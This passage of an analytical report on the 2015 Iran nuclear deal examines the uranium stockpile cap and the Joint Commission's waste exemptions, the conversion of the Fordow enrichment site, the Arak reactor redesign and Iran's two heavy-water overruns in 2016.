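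The IAEA uses the same figure in its reports. The other common forms contain less added weight, so the cap allowed fewer kilograms of them:

| Form | Uranium by weight | Amount equal to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the gas for enrichment | 68 percent | 300 kg |
| Uranium dioxide (UO2), the usual reactor fuel | 88 percent | 230 kg |
| Triuranium octoxide (U3O8), an oxide powder | 85 percent | 239 kg |

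The 300 kg cap is a weight of uranium hexafluoride, but the IAEA reports Iran's stock as a weight of uranium alone, so a published figure of 250 kg would have been well over the limit.

The cap adjusted for the chemical form of the uranium but not for its enrichment level. A kilogram of uranium at 2 percent counted as much toward the cap as a kilogram at 3.67 percent, although it took less separative work to produce. A cap measured in separative work would have captured Iran's head start toward weapons-grade uranium more exactly, but the parties would have had to agree on tails levels and a formula as well as a weight.

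### Starting figures of 7,000 and 10,000 kilograms

Accounts differ on how much uranium Iran had before the deal. Henderson gives 7,154 kg of low-enriched uranium, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives 10,000 kg. The smaller figure comes from the IAEA's November 2013 report, quoted in Daily Alert (2013). That figure includes only low-enriched uranium in gas form and dates from just before the interim agreement.

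The Wisconsin Project, the research group behind Iran Watch, used IAEA data to work out what had happened to Iran's low-enriched UF6 gas by November 2015. Iran had made 16,142 kg of UF6 enriched to about 3.5 percent since it began enriching. It had used about 3,400 kg of this to make 20 percent uranium and converted about 4,334 kg to oxide, and 8,306 kg was still gas. The gas and oxide together were equivalent to about 12,640 kg of UF6.

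The 10,000 kg figure is probably a rounded total for all forms from an earlier date. Iran was adding 6 to 8 kg of gas a day, so its total would have passed 10,000 kg in the second half of 2014, during the talks. The Center also states that Iran eliminated 98 percent of its stock, which fits a fall to 300 kg from 12,640 kg (97.6 percent) better than a fall from 10,000 kg (97 percent).

The same data roughly account for the cargo that left for Russia on 28 December 2015, which US Secretary of State Kerry put at over 25,000 pounds (11.3 tonnes). If Iran kept 300 kg of gas, it had about 8,000 kg to send. The oxide, weighed as uranium dioxide, adds about 3,300 kg, which brings the total to 11.3 tonnes. The match is partly coincidence, since the ship also carried 20 percent material and some of the oxide never left Iran, but it suggests that the announced weight combined gas and oxide. The uranium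 alone would have weighed closer to 8 tonnes.

*Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia* (Sanger and Kramer, 2015) reports that part of the natural uranium Iran received in exchange for its enriched uranium came from Kazakhstan. According to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, the IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had no more than 300 kg of its enriched stockpile left, a finding that depended on what the parties had agreed to exclude from the count.

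### Reactor fuel

The negotiators had to exclude reactor fuel, or the cap would have shut down Iran's reactors. A year's fuel for Bushehr contains more than 100 times as much uranium as the cap allowed. Even the small redesigned reactor at Arak needed about 350 kg of uranium dioxide to fill its core, which contains about 50% more uranium than the cap allowed.

Annex I set stricter conditions the more Iran was involved in making the fuel. Fuel assemblies that Russia designed, made and licensed for reactors it had supplied did not count against the cap. Assemblies from other foreign makers did not count once the supplier and Iran's regulator had certified them. Fuel made in Iran counted unless a technical working group of the Joint Commission agreed that Iran could not readily turn it back into UF6. Fuel might qualify if it contained impurities such as burnable poisons, which absorb neutrons,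 or if Iran would have to dissolve and purify it before conversion. The group was to write objective criteria within a year, and the IAEA would check that Iran followed the approved manufacturing process.

Uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent had its own rules. On 24 December 2015 the Joint Commission approved a plan for the Tehran reactor's partly finished fuel plates. Iran would send them abroad before Implementation Day and get them back in batches containing no more than 5 kg of oxide. It would receive each new batch only after the IAEA had verified that it had used the previous one. Iran also had to irradiate its finished fuel until it gave off at least 1 rem (a unit of radiation dose) an hour at a distance of one metre, and keep it above that level for 15 years. This is why the IAEA could report in January 2016 that Iran had irradiated all its plates.

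The threshold made the fuel harder to handle, but Albright and Stricker noted in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016) that much of it was only "lightly irradiated". Plants for turning plates or scrap back into gas were already banned, and the decision extended the ban to any single component of such a plant, so Iran could not assemble one in stages.

### Waste and residues

Annex I mentions fuel and scrap but not waste. Every plant that handles uranium gas or powder leaves some uranium behind in sludge, filters, contaminated equipment and pipes. The limit applied to the "total" stockpile, but neither side had defined "total". The Joint Commission settled most of these cases on 6 January 2016, ten days before Implementation Day, and made two more decisions over the following year. The table lists all the decisions, using the texts that the IAEA later circulated and the Joint Commission (2017)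 decision on the powder plant.

| Date | What Iran could leave out | Condition | Limit on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2016 | Solid, liquid and sludge waste containing low-enriched uranium | No plant to recover the uranium for 15 years; storage under IAEA safeguards | None |
| 6 January 2016 | Laboratory contamination at nearly 20 percent | Only in facilities that the IAEA knew had handled such uranium | None |
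| 6 January 2016 | Residue in the equipment that had turned 20 percent gas into oxide | Iran first runs depleted uranium through it to bring the residue to 3.67 percent or less | None |
| 6 January 2016 | Laboratory standards, reference sources and inspection samples | None | 6 kg at up to 5 percent, 1 kg at nearly 20 percent |
| 18 December 2016 | Uranium at up to 3.67 percent that Iran had tested or irradiated in the Tehran reactor | At least 1 rem an hour at one metre until January 2031 | None |
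| 10 January 2017 | Residue in the powder plant at Isfahan | Flushing with depleted uranium; no recovery plant for 15 years | None |

Most of these decisions extend Annex I's test for Iranian-made fuel, which was whether Iran could easily turn the uranium back into gas. This is reasonable in principle, since a breakout needs gas. But the commission treated the uranium in waste as unrecoverable on condition that, for 15 years, Iran built no plant to recover it. A government that had decided to make a bomb would have no reason to respect that condition. The protection would then have come from the time needed to build the plant and from the inspectors watching the waste.

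### The dispute over secret exemptions

The January 2016 decisions became public on 1 September 2016, when Albright and Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security published a paper about them. They alleged that the Joint Commission had secretly exempted some of Iran's uranium, heavy water and hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material). A senior official had told them that without these decisions some of Iran's nuclear facilities would not have complied with the deal by Implementation Day. They also wrote that the Obama administration had told Congress about the main decisions in confidence. Reuters could not verify the paper, which relied on officials whom Albright would not name (*US, others agreed secret exemptions for Iran*, 2016).

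The administration denied that Iran had received any "exceptions". State Department spokesman John Kirby argued that the limit applied to "usable" low-enriched uranium, meaning uranium Iran could enrich further. In a follow-up, *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, Albright and Stricker replied that officials had earlier told them to call the decisions "exemptions", not "exceptions". They conceded that Kirby's argument might be defensible but asked who had judged the uranium unusable, and on what technical grounds. Their first paper had argued that separating uranium from such waste is usually straightforward, and that a country racing for a bomb would do so even if it would be uneconomic in peacetime.

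Iran's foreign ministry and the IAEA both published the decisions on 23 December, and this largely settled the factual dispute. According to IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016), the ministry wanted to prevent "baseless reports" in the Western media. The decisions confirm that the commission had excluded waste and laboratory contamination before Implementation Day, as Albright and Stricker had written. They also support Kirby's account of the reasoning, since the commission had judged the uranium unrecoverable. However, the word "usable" was his own. Annex I limits the total stockpile, and its only test of usability applies to fuel made in Iran.

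Albright and Stricker's complaint about secrecy was the stronger part of their case. The decisions contain no sensitive technical information, and publishing them in January 2016 would have done the parties little harm. Iran's own foreign ministry published them, although some experts thought that Iran might leave the deal if such problems became public.

### How much uranium was in dispute

The original paper gave no total for the exempted waste, as the Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions* pointed out. In their follow-up, Albright and Stricker cited a former IAEA safeguards official who thought the waste might contain more than 100 kg of low-enriched uranium, perhaps considerably more. They described this as roughly 1 percent of the 16,000 kg of gas Iran had produced. One percent would be 160 kg of gas, containing about 108 kg of uranium.

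The figure is uncertain, and Albright and Stricker called it preliminary. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) mentions more than 100 kg of "liquid or solid waste containing low-enriched uranium". If the waste itself weighed that much, the uranium in it weighed less.

US officials told the institute in the summer of 2015 that they expected Iran to empty the powder plant at Isfahan, which had turned low-enriched gas into uranium dioxide. Iran shipped out nearly all the oxide it had made there, but some stayed in the pipes and tanks, and this residue counted towards the cap. Albright and Stricker estimated the residue at 100 to 200 kg. In July 2016 Russia's envoy in Vienna, Vladimir Voronkov, told the news agency TASS that the uranium discovered in pipes and other equipment exceeded the 300 kg limit. The commission set up a working group that month to look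 for a solution.

The IAEA asked Iran in August 2016 to reassess the amount. Iran's revised estimate, which it sent in February 2017, was 99.9 kg, and the IAEA (2017) found this consistent with its own assessment. By then the commission had decided how Iran could stop counting the residue:

1. Iran feeds depleted uranium through the equipment until what comes out is no more enriched than natural uranium.
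2. It dilutes any enriched uranium that has come out to the natural level or below.
3. While the process is under way, neither the residue nor the output counts towards the cap, but Iran has only 120 days to finish.

Iran started on 31 January 2017, so it had until the end of May. Diluting 100 kg of uranium from 3.5 percent to the natural level takes about 900 kg of tails at 0.4 percent, and Iran had tonnes of tails.

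Albright (2017), in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material*, welcomed the dilution but asked why the decision also banned a recovery plant, reasoning that if the uranium mixed, there would be nothing left to recover. As worded, the ban applies to uranium still stuck in the equipment after the flushing, and the dilution applies to what comes out. Depleted uranium flowing past a solid deposit might not mix with it completely, so the ban may still have had a purpose. Albright also worried about a clause that let Iran use the same procedure again if it restarted the plant.

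Together, the waste and the residue may have contained about 208 kg of uranium, slightly more than the cap. If all of it had been recoverable, Iran could have held about 410 kg while reporting 203. Producing one significant quantity takes about 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, so the exemptions could at most have raised Iran's permitted stock from about a quarter of that amount to about half. If the official's estimate was right, those who called the quantities trivial were wrong, but the exempted uranium was never enough for a bomb.

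The open-ended exemption for future waste mattered less. Iran's permitted centrifuges could have made about 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium in a full year, and waste at 1 percent would have added about 12 kg to the exempt material.

### Who decided what counted

The IAEA's published figures show how much the counting rules mattered. In November 2016 it reported that Iran's stock had not exceeded 300 kg of gas, but that it and Iran were still discussing how much uranium was in the powder plant. In February 2017 it published a figure for the stock, the first since the deal took effect, according to the institute's reading of its earlier reports. *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit* (Murphy, 2017) gives that figure as 101.7 kg of uranium, after 99.9 kg of residue had stopped counting. Adding the residue back gives 201.6 kg, only 1.2 kg below the limit of 202.8 kg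 of uranium, which is the amount in 300 kg of gas. The reported stock had halved because the commission changed what counted, although Iran had not shipped out the residue.

The figure was still more informative than a bare statement that Iran was under the cap. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, said the commission's clarifications had made the extra detail possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Meets, Discusses Iran* (2017). The Institute for Science and International Security wanted the agency to publish Iran's whole inventory by chemical form, with the share that counted towards the cap, which would have let outsiders tell a real reduction from a new exemption. The IAEA kept to a single figure. Its report for February 2018 gives 109.5 kg, "based on the JCPOA and decisions of the Joint Commission" (IAEA, 2018).

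The parties had a common unit in uranium weight, but a stockpile cap also needs a definition of what counts and someone to rule on borderline cases. The definition was still unsettled a year after the deal took effect, when the commission promised in a January 2017 decision to hold more expert talks about Iran's concerns over the stockpile rule. Without the commission, Iran might have broken the deal on its first day because of contaminated sludge, or each government might have interpreted "total" in its own way.

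The commission's weakness was that its members were the parties themselves. By January 2016 Iran wanted sanctions relief and the other governments wanted the deal to start, so none of them had much reason to insist on a strict count. Publication was the main check on that incentive, but it came eleven months late. A cap on the amount of exempt waste would have been another check. The commission had capped laboratory standards at 6 kg and 1 kg, and it could have set a similar limit for waste once the IAEA had measured its uranium content.

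## Converting the Fordow site

The caps on centrifuges, enrichment level and stockpile limited how much enriched uranium Iran could make in a given time, wherever it put its machines. The deal also limited where Iran could enrich, mainly because of Fordow, a plant in tunnels under a mountain about 20 km north of the city of Qom. A one-year breakout time would have given other governments months to respond with diplomacy, sanctions or, as a last resort, bombing, but bombing might have failed at Fordow. AP's *Iran may run centrifuges at fortified site*, published during the talks in March 2015, described the site as resistant and "possibly impervious" to air attack. American bombers struck it in June 2025, and the extent of the damage was unclear afterwards.

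Fordow was small, but the last stages of enrichment need little capacity. Bringing one significant quantity of uranium from 20 to 90 percent takes about 430 SWU. Fordow's 2,710 IR-1 centrifuges, at 0.9 SWU a year each, could have done that in about two months. Iran could have done most of the enrichment at Natanz before anyone attacked that site, then finished at Fordow, which is under a mountain.

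### A secret plant near Qom

Iran disclosed the plant in a letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, French and British leaders announced that Iran had been building it in secret for several years. In The American Presidency Project's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), US officials say that they had known about the site for years and that Iran had recently learned it was no longer secret.

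The officials argued that the plant was the wrong size for a civilian purpose. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough for "a bomb or two a year". At 0.9 SWU each, 3,000 IR-1s could do 2,700 SWU a year, so they would need more than 40 years to enrich one year's fuel for the Bushehr reactor. They would need two years to make enough material for one bomb if they started from natural uranium. The officials' estimate of one or two bombs a year is right only if Iran fed the centrifuges low-enriched uranium, which leaves about 1,460 SWU of work per bomb.

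Iran told the IAEA in an October 2009 letter that Natanz was under threat of attack, and that it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" so that enrichment could continue if the attack came. This would explain why the plant was built inside a mountain and, partly, why it was kept secret. The threat did not exempt Iran from reporting the plant. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had stopped applying the rule in March 2007, but the IAEA held that Iran was still bound by it. Iran also said construction began in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed building work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

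Based on documents that Israel seized from an Iranian archive in 2018, Albright, Pabian and Stricker conclude in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* that construction began as early as 2002 as part of a weapons programme. Iran designed the plant to turn low-enriched uranium into weapons-grade material for one or two bombs a year, which agrees with what the American officials had inferred from its size.

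The archive does not cover the plant's fate after 2003, when Iran reorganised the weapons programme. For 2009, Albright and colleagues rely on what inspectors saw on their first visit. In one of the two halls, workers were stripping out pipes and cutting away rock to make room for larger feed equipment. Iran explained that it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. Some inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting a hall meant for weapons-grade uranium, which needs smaller feed tanks, into one for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA mentioned none of this in its public report that November. It confirmed that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted, but wanted a better explanation of the plant's purpose. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence contradicts the inspectors' suspicion. The case for a military origin is strong,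 but it is less certain that Iran still intended to make weapons-grade uranium there in 2009.

Iran told the IAEA in June 2011 that it would enrich uranium to 20 percent at Fordow instead of 5 percent, and it started that December, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*. This meant Iran was making its most worrying nuclear material in its best-protected plant.

### From closing the plant to converting it

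The United States and its European partners first wanted Iran to close the Fordow plant. In April 2012 their officials told the New York Times that they would demand its "immediate closure and ultimate dismantling", according to Global Issues' *U.S.-Israel Deal to Demand Qom Closure Threatens Nuclear Talks* (2012). The six powers put a similar demand to Iran that year, and also called on it to stop enriching to 20 percent and export its 20 percent stock. PBS (2012) reported that the package was nicknamed "stop, shut, and ship" and that Iran had rejected it.

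Israel had pressed for the demand. Its defence minister, Ehud Barak, had long argued that Iran could put most of its enrichment capacity beyond the reach of an Israeli air strike by moving centrifuges into the mountain. The Arms Control Association's *What's Next after Moscow* (2012) describes the resulting fear that Israel would feel compelled to attack early. Limiting Fordow might therefore reduce the pressure for a preventive war and preserve the option of stopping a breakout by force.

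Iranian officials objected to this reasoning. In an interview in Common Dreams' *Iran Reveals Proposal Ensuring Against Nuclear Breakout* (2014), Foreign Minister Javad Zarif summed up the American argument as "you can't have this facility, because otherwise we can't bomb it". Paul Pillar, a former US intelligence officer for the region, had made much the same criticism in 2012. Zarif's description was fair, but Iran had itself told the IAEA that it built the plant to withstand an attack. Both sides thus agreed on why Fordow mattered, and compromise was hard because a plant that could protect Iran's civilian enrichment from bombing could protect a breakout equally well.

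The six powers gradually asked for less. By April 2013 they wanted Iran only to suspend operations at Fordow, and left open the possibility of a later restart, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*. Iran offered to stop installing centrifuges there. An Iranian official had said in February 2013 that Fordow "will never be shut down", according to The Tower. In December 2013 Obama still said that Iran did not need "an underground, fortified facility like Fordo" for a peaceful programme, Iran Times (2013) reported.

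By March 2015 the negotiators were discussing a trade in which Iran would run about 480 centrifuges at Fordow on elements such as zinc, xenon or germanium instead of uranium, and would accept tighter limits at Natanz and on research. Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told AP that the Obama administration was negotiating "any deal for a deal's sake". Under the final deal, Iran could operate fewer than 480 centrifuges at Fordow but keep many more installed there.

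### What stayed in the tunnels

Annex I of the deal required Iran to convert Fordow into a "nuclear, physics, and technology centre". For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium, conduct enrichment research or keep nuclear material there. It could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, in six cascades of 174, in one of the plant's two wings.

| Cascades | Centrifuges | What Iran had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two that had never held uranium | 348 | Convert them to make stable isotopes, in partnership with Russia |
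| Two more | 348 | Leave them idle from the start |
| Two more | 348 | Keep them spinning empty until the isotope cascades were ready, then leave them idle |
| All the rest | About 1,670 | Move them to the monitored store at Natanz |

Stable isotopes are non-radioactive forms of an element, and some are used in medicine, industry and research. Centrifuges can separate them by weight, as they do with uranium isotopes. The Bipartisan Policy Center read Annex I as letting two cascades keep enriching uranium until the isotope work was ready, but the ban on nuclear material at Fordow ruled that out.

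Iran also had to remove equipment, and how much depended on the part of the plant. It had to clear the empty wing of its pipes, cabling, stations for feeding and withdrawing uranium, and even the blocks on which the centrifuges stood. It had to disconnect the isotope cascades from the main uranium feed line and put most of their uranium pipes into monitored storage at Fordow itself. Iran could leave the four idle cascades intact except for the pipework that could link one to another. It would therefore have had to rebuild the empty wing almost from scratch, but the idle cascades were nearly complete.

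### The argument over idle machines

Critics objected that centrifuges still connected to their pipes and wiring could be enriching again within months, or sooner. Albright told AP that a few hundred centrifuges would not be a huge threat anywhere else, but that at Fordow they "keep the infrastructure in place". Heinonen told AP that "every machine counts". Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, seemed to confirm their fears in April 2018 by saying that Fordow could be enriching to 20 percent again in four days, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran Continues to Advance Nuclear Program*. The United States left the deal a month later, and Salehi had good reason to make Iran sound ready. But his claim wasn't absurd, given how quickly Iran had reached nearly 20 percent at Natanz in 2010.

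After Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, SpaceWar reported Salehi's announcement that all 1,044 machines there were enriching. That total would include the 348 that the deal had set aside for isotopes, so Iran could reverse even the more thorough part of the conversion.

The deal addressed the objection through inspections, allowing the IAEA to visit Fordow every day for 15 years. Inspectors had a simpler task there than at Natanz, where Iran could legally enrich uranium and they had to measure both the enrichment level and the amount produced. At Fordow any uranium was a violation, apart from residue of earlier work, which the IAEA was to measure at the outset as a baseline. To restart enrichment, Iran would have had to bring in cylinders of uranium gas and connect them, and an inspector would probably have noticed within a day or so. A later case suggests that visits could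 catch much subtler changes. In early 2023, when Iran was enriching at Fordow again, an unannounced IAEA visit found that it had altered the plant's set-up without declaring it, according to NTI.

Daily visits guard well against a secret restart, but less well against an open one. If Iran had expelled the inspectors and started the machines, other governments would have known at once. But they would still have faced working centrifuges under a mountain, and Iran would have saved the time it needed to bring machines back from Natanz. The danger was limited because all 1,044 centrifuges would have added only about a fifth to the capacity at Natanz.

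Removing the four idle cascades would have answered most of the objection. It would have made little practical difference to Iran, because the deal let it use those machines only to supply spares for the isotope work. Iran probably valued them as political proof that it had not given up the site, and perhaps also as a hedge in case the deal collapsed.

The promise of a research centre was vaguer than the prohibitions, since Annex I set no deadline for the conversion and named no project except the isotope work. *Conversion of Fordow* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) found that Iran had converted little else. Iran had meanwhile improved its ability to build centrifuges in the plant's support area, above ground and a few kilometres from the tunnels. They considered this a loophole. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's hard to attack underground nuke facility part of increasing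 threat*, their report argued that Iran had exploited doubts about how soon it had to convert the site and whether the terms covered only the tunnels. The ban on enrichment had no such ambiguity, and in 2017 the IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying with it.

### One enrichment site

To guard against a second Fordow, the deal required that Natanz be the only place in Iran for uranium enrichment and enrichment research for 15 years. Iran also agreed to install centrifuges and related equipment only at the places and for the purposes that the deal specified, even if the machines would never touch uranium. Outside Natanz, Iran could use centrifuges only at Fordow to produce isotopes, at a research centre in Tehran for mechanical tests, and at its monitored factories to prepare the isotope machines.

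The rule made violations easier to establish. In 2009 the legal dispute over Fordow was about when Iran had to report a plant it was still building. Under the deal, a second enrichment plant would have been a violation whether or not Iran reported it. Inspectors who found a cascade anywhere else would not have had to prove what it was for.

They would have had to find it first. If the IAEA suspected activity at an undeclared site, Annex I laid down these steps:

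1. The IAEA explains its concern and asks Iran for clarification.
2. If the answer does not satisfy it, the IAEA requests access, and the two sides have 14 days to settle the matter, by a visit or by other means.
3. If they fail, the Joint Commission has 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by the votes of at least five of its eight members.
4. Iran has 3 days to carry it out.

The process could therefore take 24 days from the request for access. Fordow's history is a rough guide to what Iran could have hidden in that time. Inspectors first visited in October 2009 and, by Albright and colleagues' account, returned two weeks later. Between the visits, Iran removed all the pipework from the hall it was altering. So 24 days might have been enough to empty a hall that had never held uranium. Iran could not have hidden the tunnels, however, and once a plant has handled uranium, stray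 particles are much harder to remove than pipes.

The single-site rule and the ban on enrichment at Fordow would have expired after 15 years, leaving Iran free to build new plants, including underground ones. Iran's promise to apply modified Code 3.1 had no end date, so Iran would still have had to tell the IAEA about any new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

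## Closing the plutonium route at Arak

The limits on centrifuges, enrichment level, stockpile and sites all concerned enriched uranium. Iran was also building a reactor near the city of Arak that would have run on natural, unenriched uranium and made plutonium, the other material for a bomb. Iran could therefore have obeyed every uranium limit and still produced about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. According to *In Heavy Water* (Hibbs 2013), the reactor could eventually pose as great a proliferation risk as the enrichment programme.

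### How a heavy-water reactor makes plutonium

When a U-235 atom splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons. Some of them split more U-235 and keep the chain reaction going. U-238 atoms absorb many of the rest and become uranium-239, which quickly decays into plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues explain in *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor* that almost every spare neutron in a reactor fueled with natural uranium therefore goes into making plutonium.

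Natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, which absorbs too many neutrons. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer, so a state that has it can run a reactor without enriching uranium. India, Israel and Pakistan have all made weapons plutonium this way. India's CIRUS reactor, which had the same thermal power as the Arak design (40 megawatts), produced on average about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

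The plutonium stays inside the used fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. The fuel is so radioactive that operators must do this by remote control behind heavy shielding. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that separating enough plutonium for one bomb takes one to three months. Iran had done plutonium separation experiments in the 1990s, according to the IAEA, but it had no reprocessing plant, and Ahmad and colleagues knew of no evidence that it was building one.

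### What the original design could have made

Ahmad and colleagues modelled the reactor running 300 days a year, with each batch of fuel staying in for about three and a half years. Over that period the operators would have unloaded fuel containing 27 kg of plutonium, or about 7.7 kg a year. The IAEA counts 8 kg as one bomb's worth. Counting the fuel still in the reactor, the site could have held up to 50 kg, enough for about six bombs.

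Other estimates are higher. The Belfer Center's guide, *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, gives one or two weapons' worth a year, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International cites 8 to 12 kg. The difference probably comes mainly from how long the fuel stays in the reactor, since more of the plutonium splits or changes into heavier isotopes over time. A reactor makes at most about 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so running at 40 megawatts for 300 days would produce no more than about 12 kg, or one and a half bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure.

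Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear analyst, thought the Arak reactor's purpose was military. In *The Plutonium Option* (2013), he wrote that many people had doubted this little since 2002, when the heavy-water plant at Arak became public knowledge. Iran said the reactor was for producing medical isotopes and testing fuel and materials. The type of reactor supports Asculai's suspicion, but the lack of a reprocessing plant counts against it.

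### Redesigning the reactor

The European powers had offered Iran a light-water research reactor in 2005, and the six powers still wanted Iran to scrap the Arak project in early 2014. Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, refused, calling the reactor a scientific and technological achievement, but he offered to change its design so that it would make less plutonium.

There was a precedent in Algeria. In 1991 the United States discovered that China was building a heavy-water reactor there, and estimated that it could make 10 to 13 kg of plutonium a year. China replied that the reactor would run at 15 megawatts, not the 50 that Washington feared, on uranium enriched to 3 percent. The United States calculated that such a reactor would make slightly less than 1 kg a year, and the crisis ended once Algeria also accepted IAEA safeguards.

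The deal applied the same idea to Arak. A reactor needs a certain amount of U-235 for a given power, and enriched fuel provides that amount with much less U-238. The table compares the original reactor, as Ahmad and colleagues modelled it, with the conceptual design in Annex I, which the EEAS publishes.

| | Original design | Redesigned reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Power (thermal) | 40 megawatts | At most 20 megawatts |
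| Fuel | Natural uranium | Uranium at up to 3.67 percent |
| Uranium in the core | About 8,700 kg | About 310 kg |
| U-238 atoms for each U-235 atom | 140 | 26 |
| Plutonium a year | About 8 kg | About 1.3 kg |
| Time to make 8 kg | About a year | About six years |

The last two figures for the new design follow from Annex I, which gives an expected output of about 850 grams of plutonium-239 at 78 percent purity after a 250-day cycle. That means 1.09 kg of plutonium in all, or 1.3 kg over 300 days. Plutonium output falls proportionally less than the amount of U-238, because sparser U-238 atoms shield one another less from neutrons and each is more likely to absorb a neutron.

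The parties also agreed that the new reactor would not make weapons-grade plutonium "in normal operation", but this promise added little. The original reactor would not have done so either. Under the US definition, weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 7 percent of the isotope plutonium-240, and the plutonium in the original reactor's fuel would have contained 21 percent after three and a half years. The US Department of Energy judged in 1997 that even a state with simple technology could make a bomb from such material. Operators can also get purer plutonium by unloading the fuel early. The protection came from the small quantity of plutonium the new reactor could make, since each early unloading would yield less than 1 kg and use up a whole core of enriched fuel.

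### The other measures

Several further commitments, mostly in Annex I, made it harder for Iran to return to the original design, build another reactor like it or extract plutonium:

- Iran had to take out the calandria, the vessel that would have held the fuel and heavy water, and fill its openings with concrete. It kept the vessel, but the IAEA had to be able to verify that it was unusable.
- Iran could not make or test natural-uranium fuel for the old design, and it had to store what it already had under continuous IAEA monitoring.
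- All spent fuel from the new reactor was to leave Iran for the reactor's lifetime, within a year of unloading or once the recipient country judged it safe to move.
- For 15 years Iran could not reprocess spent fuel or build a plant that could, apart from work on medical and industrial isotopes. It also needed the Joint Commission's approval for any shielded hot cell larger than 6 cubic metres.
- Under the deal's main text, Iran could build no other heavy-water reactors for 15 years.

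Iran removed the calandria before Implementation Day. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the core as "removed and destroyed". This slightly overstates what happened, because the vessel stayed in Iran with concrete in its openings.

Iran could in theory have misused a converted reactor by loading it with natural uranium. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that this would require about 2,700 new fuel rods, nine months of operation at 40 megawatts and months of reprocessing. By their estimate, the process would take at least a year and inspectors would quickly notice. They assumed that Iran would keep the original vessel, but the deal replaced it with one built around a compact core, which would probably have made switching to natural uranium harder.

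The bigger remaining source of plutonium was the Bushehr power reactor. If Iran had unloaded a year's fuel there after several months, the fuel would have contained about 50 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. Russia had agreed to take back Bushehr's spent fuel, and the IAEA inspected the reactor every quarter. But while the deal firmly committed Iran to sending away Arak's spent fuel, Iran said only that it "intends" to do the same for its other reactors. The ban on reprocessing therefore mattered more for Bushehr than for Arak, and it lasted only 15 years.

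### The heavy-water cap and its two overruns

Heavy water cannot fuel a bomb, but a large stock would have let Iran start a second reactor like the first. The deal's main text, which USIP reproduces, ruled out any "accumulation of heavy water in Iran" for 15 years. Annex I was less strict, requiring Iran to offer for export any heavy water beyond its needs. Those needs were estimated at 130 tonnes before the redesigned reactor started and 90 tonnes afterwards, including the water inside it. The redesigned reactor would have held only 60 to 70 tonnes, so 130 tonnes was enough for two.

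Iran's heavy water plant could make 16 to 20 tonnes a year, and the deal did not require it to stop when the stock reached the 130-tonne limit. Iran exceeded that limit twice in 2016.

The first time was in February. On the 13th and 14th, inspectors measured and sealed 20 tonnes that Iran was preparing to export. On the 17th they found that the stock had reached 130.9 tonnes, according to the IAEA report reproduced by The Iran Primer. Exporting the 20 tonnes then brought the stock back down. A US official quoted by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw said Iran had not tried to hide anything. FDD's critical policy brief *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran’s Heavy Water* (2016) pointed to a footnote in which the agency said it had yet to verify the amount shipped. The criticism was fair, though inspectors had measured the water before it left.

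On 8 November the IAEA found 130.1 tonnes of heavy water. Iran first proposed to export 5 tonnes, then added 6 more. Inspectors sealed the 11 tonnes on 12 and 13 November, the shipment left on the 19th, and the IAEA verified it at its destination on 6 December.

At the plant's normal rate, the February excess was less than three weeks' production and the November excess about two days'. Neither brought Iran closer to a bomb, since it had no working heavy-water reactor. The political damage was greater. Reuters' *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit* (2016) came out hours after Donald Trump, who had strongly criticised the deal, won the US presidential election. According to JURIST's *IAEA* (2016), Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, said such situations should not recur if the deal was to keep international confidence.

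Reuters called the heavy water cap a "soft limit", which fits its wording. The cap was a round estimate of Iran's needs, a poor basis for declaring a violation over a tenth of a tonne. It also set no deadline for exports and no point at which production had to stop, so a plant running at its usual rate would exceed the cap whenever buyers were slow. By contrast, the uranium stockpile cap allowed "no more than" 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride and required Iran to sell or dilute the rest. Requiring Iran to start exporting heavy water at a lower level would probably have prevented both overruns with little burden on Iran.

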